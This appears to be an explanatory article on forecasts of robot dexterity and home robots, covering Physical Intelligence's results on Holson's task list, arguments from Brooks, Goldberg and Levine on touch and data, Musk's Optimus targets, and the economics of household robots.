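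To test whether large-scale robot training mattered, Physical Intelligence also fine-tuned a standard vision-language model that had not had this training. That model never completed a task and got 9% of the way on average. Most of the tasks needed less than nine hours of new demonstrations, not counting all the robot data the main model had already learned from.

### How a camera can replace a sense of force

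In September Holson had described learning from demonstration accurately and listed its weaknesses. Robots trained this way had no sense of touch, no force feedback at the wrist and little control over individual fingers, and they seemed precise only to within one to three centimetres. He then looked for tasks beyond these limits. He thought spreading peanut butter required force feedback, and that turning a sock inside out or handling a key required a hand with many nimble fingers.

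Physical Intelligence's robots did all three using cameras and simple pincer grippers. "I was wrong on all those counts," Holson wrote in remarks that the newsletter article *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* reprinted.

Cameras were enough because force changes the shape of soft things. Physical Intelligence mounts a camera on the robot's wrist, close to the fingers, where it can see the rubber on the gripper bend and the bread squash under the knife. For a springy material,

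$$F = kx$$

where $F$ is the force, $x$ is how far the material has bent and $k$ is its stiffness. Suppose a rubber fingertip bends one millimetre for each newton of force, which is about the weight of a small apple. If the camera shows that it has bent three millimetres, the robot is pressing with about three newtons.

The policy doesn't have to calculate this. In the demonstrations, the operator eased off when the bread began to squash, and the policy learned to make the same movement when it saw a similar image. The method should work less well on objects that barely bend, or when the gripper blocks the camera's view.

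Before anyone trained a policy, an operator could have tried to spread peanut butter by remotely controlling a robot that gave her no force feedback. Success would have shown that vision is enough for the task, at least for a person. Someone with the equipment could have run this test in an afternoon, but someone who only read robotics papers would have had no way to try it. Hands-on experience with this particular method might therefore have prevented Holson's mistake.

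Most of the experience he describes was different. He had once programmed a robot to go through a self-closing pull door, the task he later made his gold-medal door event. The robot took more than four minutes and needed a special doorstop. In 2008 he had worked on a robot hand with 22 independent joints that was extremely hard to control. The robot's other hand was a big two-fingered gripper, which he ended up using for most remote-controlled tasks, so he had a hint from his own work that simple grippers could do a lot.

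Holson was a robot builder, but other builders knew the method he was judging better than he did. His error doesn't show that observers would have done better, because no group of observers made forecasts for the same fifteen tasks. Physical Intelligence's engineers might have done better, but only a forecast they made before the results could show that.

### What he got right

Holson's predictions about the robots' hardware were much more accurate than his predictions about what they could learn. He said that a hand strong enough to handle a dress shirt would be hard to fit into a sleeve, and Physical Intelligence didn't attempt the shirt because its gripper was too wide, a problem that more demonstrations can't fix. The gripper also couldn't peel an orange unaided.

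His ranking of the tasks by difficulty was partly right. Robots had finished every bronze task by the end of the first round, but they had also done the gold-medal door while no one had claimed the silver medal for a self-closing door that the robot pushes. Physical Intelligence also thought the silver-medal sandwich task was harder than the gold-medal key task.

In April 2026 the Chinese company Xingdong Era claimed to have peeled the orange without tools, according to GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026). Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Company Swept the Embodied Intelligence Olympics* reports that this took 1 minute 47 seconds, compared with 2 minutes 46 seconds for Physical Intelligence's robot, which used a tool. It also reports that Xingdong Era completed the key task in 49 seconds, compared with 66, and learned the sock task from 120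 demonstrations, compared with 176. Both reports seem to rest on the company's own claims. If the orange counts, the remaining tasks are the push door, the dress shirt and a stricter one-handed version of the key task.

### Harder tasks and other people's homes

Holson responded to the results with a second set of fifteen tasks. Several require speed or strength, such as catching an egg thrown from three feet away or hammering a nail flush with the wood. Others involve many steps, such as taking a bag of rubbish outside and pulling the bin to the kerb. In one, the robot and a person carry a coffee table through a door together. The hardest bedroom task is putting a cover on a duvet, which the robot has 46 minutes to do under the ten-times rule.

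Holson also made the cleaning task stricter after readers complained that robots in the first round waved a sponge around without cleaning much. Now no ketchup may remain on the counter. His post lists no winners for the new set, but it gives no dates for completing the tasks, so slow progress wouldn't count against him. He guessed that one task, finding page 67 in a paperback, might not be very difficult, but said he was less confident in his guesses than he used to be.

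In March 2026 Physical Intelligence announced a form of memory that lets its models do tasks lasting more than ten minutes. But the robotics professor Jonathan Roberts, writing about the non-sporting events at Beijing's robot games in August 2026, thought the hardest part for a robot was recognising that something had gone wrong and working out what to do next.

Unfamiliar surroundings are another problem. Holson told Scientific American that each step towards handling them seems to take about ten times as much data, so collecting it takes weeks or months instead of days. The last improvements may take most of the work, as fixing rare faults does in self-driving cars.

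That is why his revised estimate for home robots was still at least six years, down from at least fifteen, which counting from early 2026 means about 2032 at the earliest. He had expected to wait much longer for even a demonstration of a robot doing something useful in a human space, but he didn't claim that turning a demonstration into a product had become quick. Like Brooks's "no earlier than" dates, his estimate is easy to satisfy because it only sets a minimum.

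### Brooks on the missing sense of touch

In September 2025, Brooks made a broader case against humanoids in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. He criticized companies that planned to train robots largely on video of people using their hands. Tesla's workers, for example, wore helmets and backpacks with five cameras while folding T-shirts and picking things up.

Optimists point out that neural networks learned to recognise speech, label images and write text once they had enough data. Brooks replies that engineers first had to put that data into a suitable form. Speech systems typically receive sound already split into frequencies with techniques from the telephone industry. Image systems have a structure modelled partly on animal vision, and language models receive text divided into words and parts of words. People had spent decades or centuries learning to record and transmit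 sound, pictures and writing, but nobody has developed a comparable way to record touch.

Brooks predicts that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. He argues that video alone can't teach dexterity, because people rely heavily on touch. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light pressure, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Brooks describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After the researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled and dropped matches, and needed four times as long.

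But the woman did light the match. Holson's rules allow a robot ten times as long as a person, so a robot as clumsy as she was would have won a medal. Touch may matter more for speed and reliability than for whether a task is possible. She could still feel forces in her muscles and the rest of her fingers, though, so the experiment doesn't show what a person could do by sight alone.

Physical Intelligence's results count against Brooks, who had cited Holson's fifteen tasks as examples of what humanoids couldn't do and had agreed with Holson's list of weaknesses. Brooks and Holson are colleagues, so their agreement was also weaker evidence than agreement between two independent experts. But the results don't refute Brooks's main claim, because Physical Intelligence used demonstrations on the robot itself, which record exactly how its arms moved and what its cameras saw. A video of a person's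 hands records neither, so the company's success is little evidence that Tesla's plan will work.

Figure, the other company Brooks criticised, added touch sensors to its next system, Helix 02. In January 2026 it showed Helix 02 using these sensors and cameras in the palms to control a humanoid through a four-minute household task with 61 actions. This may mean Brooks was right about touch, but the demonstration can't show how much each kind of sensor contributed.

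A laboratory could test Brooks's argument by training two policies on the same demonstrations, one with touch data and one without, and trying both on unfamiliar objects. It would then repeat the comparison with ten and a hundred times as many demonstrations. The policy with touch should keep its lead if Brooks is right, but if the lead disappears, cameras and more data are enough.

Brooks gains commercially if investors believe his argument. Investors had asked why his company wanted money to make more wheeled robots when humanoids would supposedly take over most human jobs within two years. His interest doesn't make his argument wrong, and Figure and Tesla have a commercial interest in the opposite view.

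### Goldberg on the data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, thinks the main problem is a shortage of data. In Science Robotics in August 2025, he pointed out that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. That is about 12.6 trillion words, at 240 words a minute without sleep. Robots have nothing close to that much recorded experience.

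Paying people to create it would be expensive. Rintamaki, in *The One Nine Thesis*, gives a price of $40 to $60 an hour for high-quality data from the real world. At $50 an hour, 100,000 years of recordings would cost

$$100{,}000 \times 8{,}766 \text{ hours} \times \$50 \approx \$44 \text{ billion}$$

A company could instead collect the data from robots already doing paid work. A fleet of 10,000 robots working day and night would take ten years to record as much. Goldberg therefore wants engineers to use conventional methods to make robots good enough to sell, then improve them with the data the robots collect. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, has done this with parcel-sorting robots.

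The comparison with reading may exaggerate the gap. An hour of video and arm movements isn't equivalent to an hour of text, and nobody knows how many hours a household robot needs. A vision-language-action model also starts with much of what a language model has learned. Physical Intelligence's experiment partly supports both sides. The model without robot training failed at everything, so web data wasn't enough, but the model with robot training learned most new tasks in under nine hours.

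The best evidence would be a record of how many hours of demonstrations each new task takes as a company collects more robot data. If a model trained on ten times as much data can learn a new chore in an unfamiliar home from a few minutes of demonstrations, the gap is closing quickly. Goldberg's warning is right if robots still need hours of new demonstrations for every home.

### Levine's date

Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence who also teaches at Berkeley, is more optimistic. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that his median date for robots to run a household by themselves was 2030. He expects robots to become useful at a few jobs first, then at more jobs as they learn from the data they collect while working.

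Levine shares the sceptics' doubts about some shortcuts, including simulations and videos of people. His essay *Sporks of AGI* compares these to a spork, which does the work of both a spoon and a fork but does neither job very well. His colleagues Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg argued in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task* that simulated data alone can't prepare a robot for the complexity of the physical world. Levine and Goldberg both want robots to learn from real work. They disagree mainly about whether learned policies can get the first robots into useful jobs or whether that will take more conventional engineering.

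Levine's date and Brooks's ten years could both be roughly right, because Levine was talking about any kind of robot and Brooks only about humanoids. If a wheeled robot with two grippers runs a household in 2031, Levine will have been off by only a year and Brooks's claim will still stand. Holson also prefers wheels for safety, because a humanoid falls over if it loses power and may have to swing a heavy leg very fast to keep its balance.

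People at Boston Dynamics, which has built walking robots for decades, disagree about when humanoids will enter homes. Its chief executive, Robert Playter, said in early 2026 that this would happen in perhaps five to ten years. Its chief strategy officer, Marc Theermann, wasn't sure the company believed in home humanoids "in the foreseeable future", according to an article excerpted by Longreads. His colleague Scott Kuindersma called the question "very high uncertainty". All three knew the same robots well, so familiarity with the robots doesn't explain why their answers differ.

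### Musk's targets for Optimus

Elon Musk has given more target dates for humanoid robots than almost anyone. He is chief executive of Tesla, which makes Optimus, but he does not build the robot himself, so his targets are closer to company plans than to a builder's forecasts.

| When Musk spoke | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | A prototype in 2022 | Met |
| April 2022 | Production in 2023, he hoped | Missed |
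| March 2025 | About 5,000 robots in 2025 | Missed |
| January 2026 | Significant production by about the end of 2026 | Due within weeks |

Musk correctly predicted when Tesla would have a prototype but expected production too early, as many executives did with self-driving cars. On an earnings call in January 2026, he said that Optimus was still in research and development and was not doing a material amount of work in Tesla's factories. That month, Tesla planned to convert car production space at its Fremont factory to build Optimus.

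Tesla could meet its latest target for building robots without customers finding them useful. The number of paying customers outside the company who keep their robots for a second year would be a better test of Musk's optimism than the number of robots built. The same applies to Figure, which investors valued at $39 billion when it had shipped about 150 robots in total, according to Activant Capital's *Robots* (2026).

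### What home robots do without an operator

Robot vacuum cleaners work autonomously in millions of homes every day. They succeed partly because the job is narrow and doesn't require hands. No robot on sale in late 2026 has shown that it can do a full range of housework in ordinary homes without remote help.

Laundry-folding robots are the closest to doing a chore that needs hands, though Weave's first one still relied on a remote operator for harder items. Early customers' experience also seems mixed. Koetsier, in *Robots won’t do chores, with OpenMind CEO Jan Liphardt*, mentions a technology journalist and others who tried one and found that it was slow and didn't leave a neat pile.

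The company 1X began taking orders for a home humanoid called Neo in October 2025, at $20,000. It planned to have staff guide the robot remotely through chores it hadn't learned, which would also provide training data. Chores done with this help aren't evidence of what the robot can do alone. Remote access also creates a security risk, because a hacker could take control of the robot's arms and cameras.

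Sacra's *$5T/year human-shaped Roomba* describes a company with a narrower goal, The Bot Company, which wants to sell a wheeled robot for under $10,000 and may start with a single frequent job such as picking up toys. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, who used to run Cruise, argues that a home robot needs to succeed only 90% to 99% of the time, while a self-driving car needs at least 99.999%. His reason is that a car's mistake can kill someone, while a home robot's mistake leaves a toy on the floor. Home robots might therefore reach the market much faster than driverless taxis did.

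This is a good argument for picking up toys. A robot that succeeds with 95% of them will leave one or two out of thirty on the floor. It is weaker for chores in which every step has to work. If a robot washes a pan in ten steps and has a 95% chance of getting each one right, it will finish without a mistake only

$$0.95^{10} \approx 60\%$$

of the time. To finish 95% of the time, it would need to get each step right about 99.5% of the time. Mistakes with hot oil, or with a frail person's arm, are also much more serious than a missed toy.

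Price may delay home robots even if they become reliable. Jan Liphardt, who runs the robotics company OpenMind, pointed out that chores are usually badly paid. He said someone would already have automated sock folding if people paid $1,000 an hour for it.
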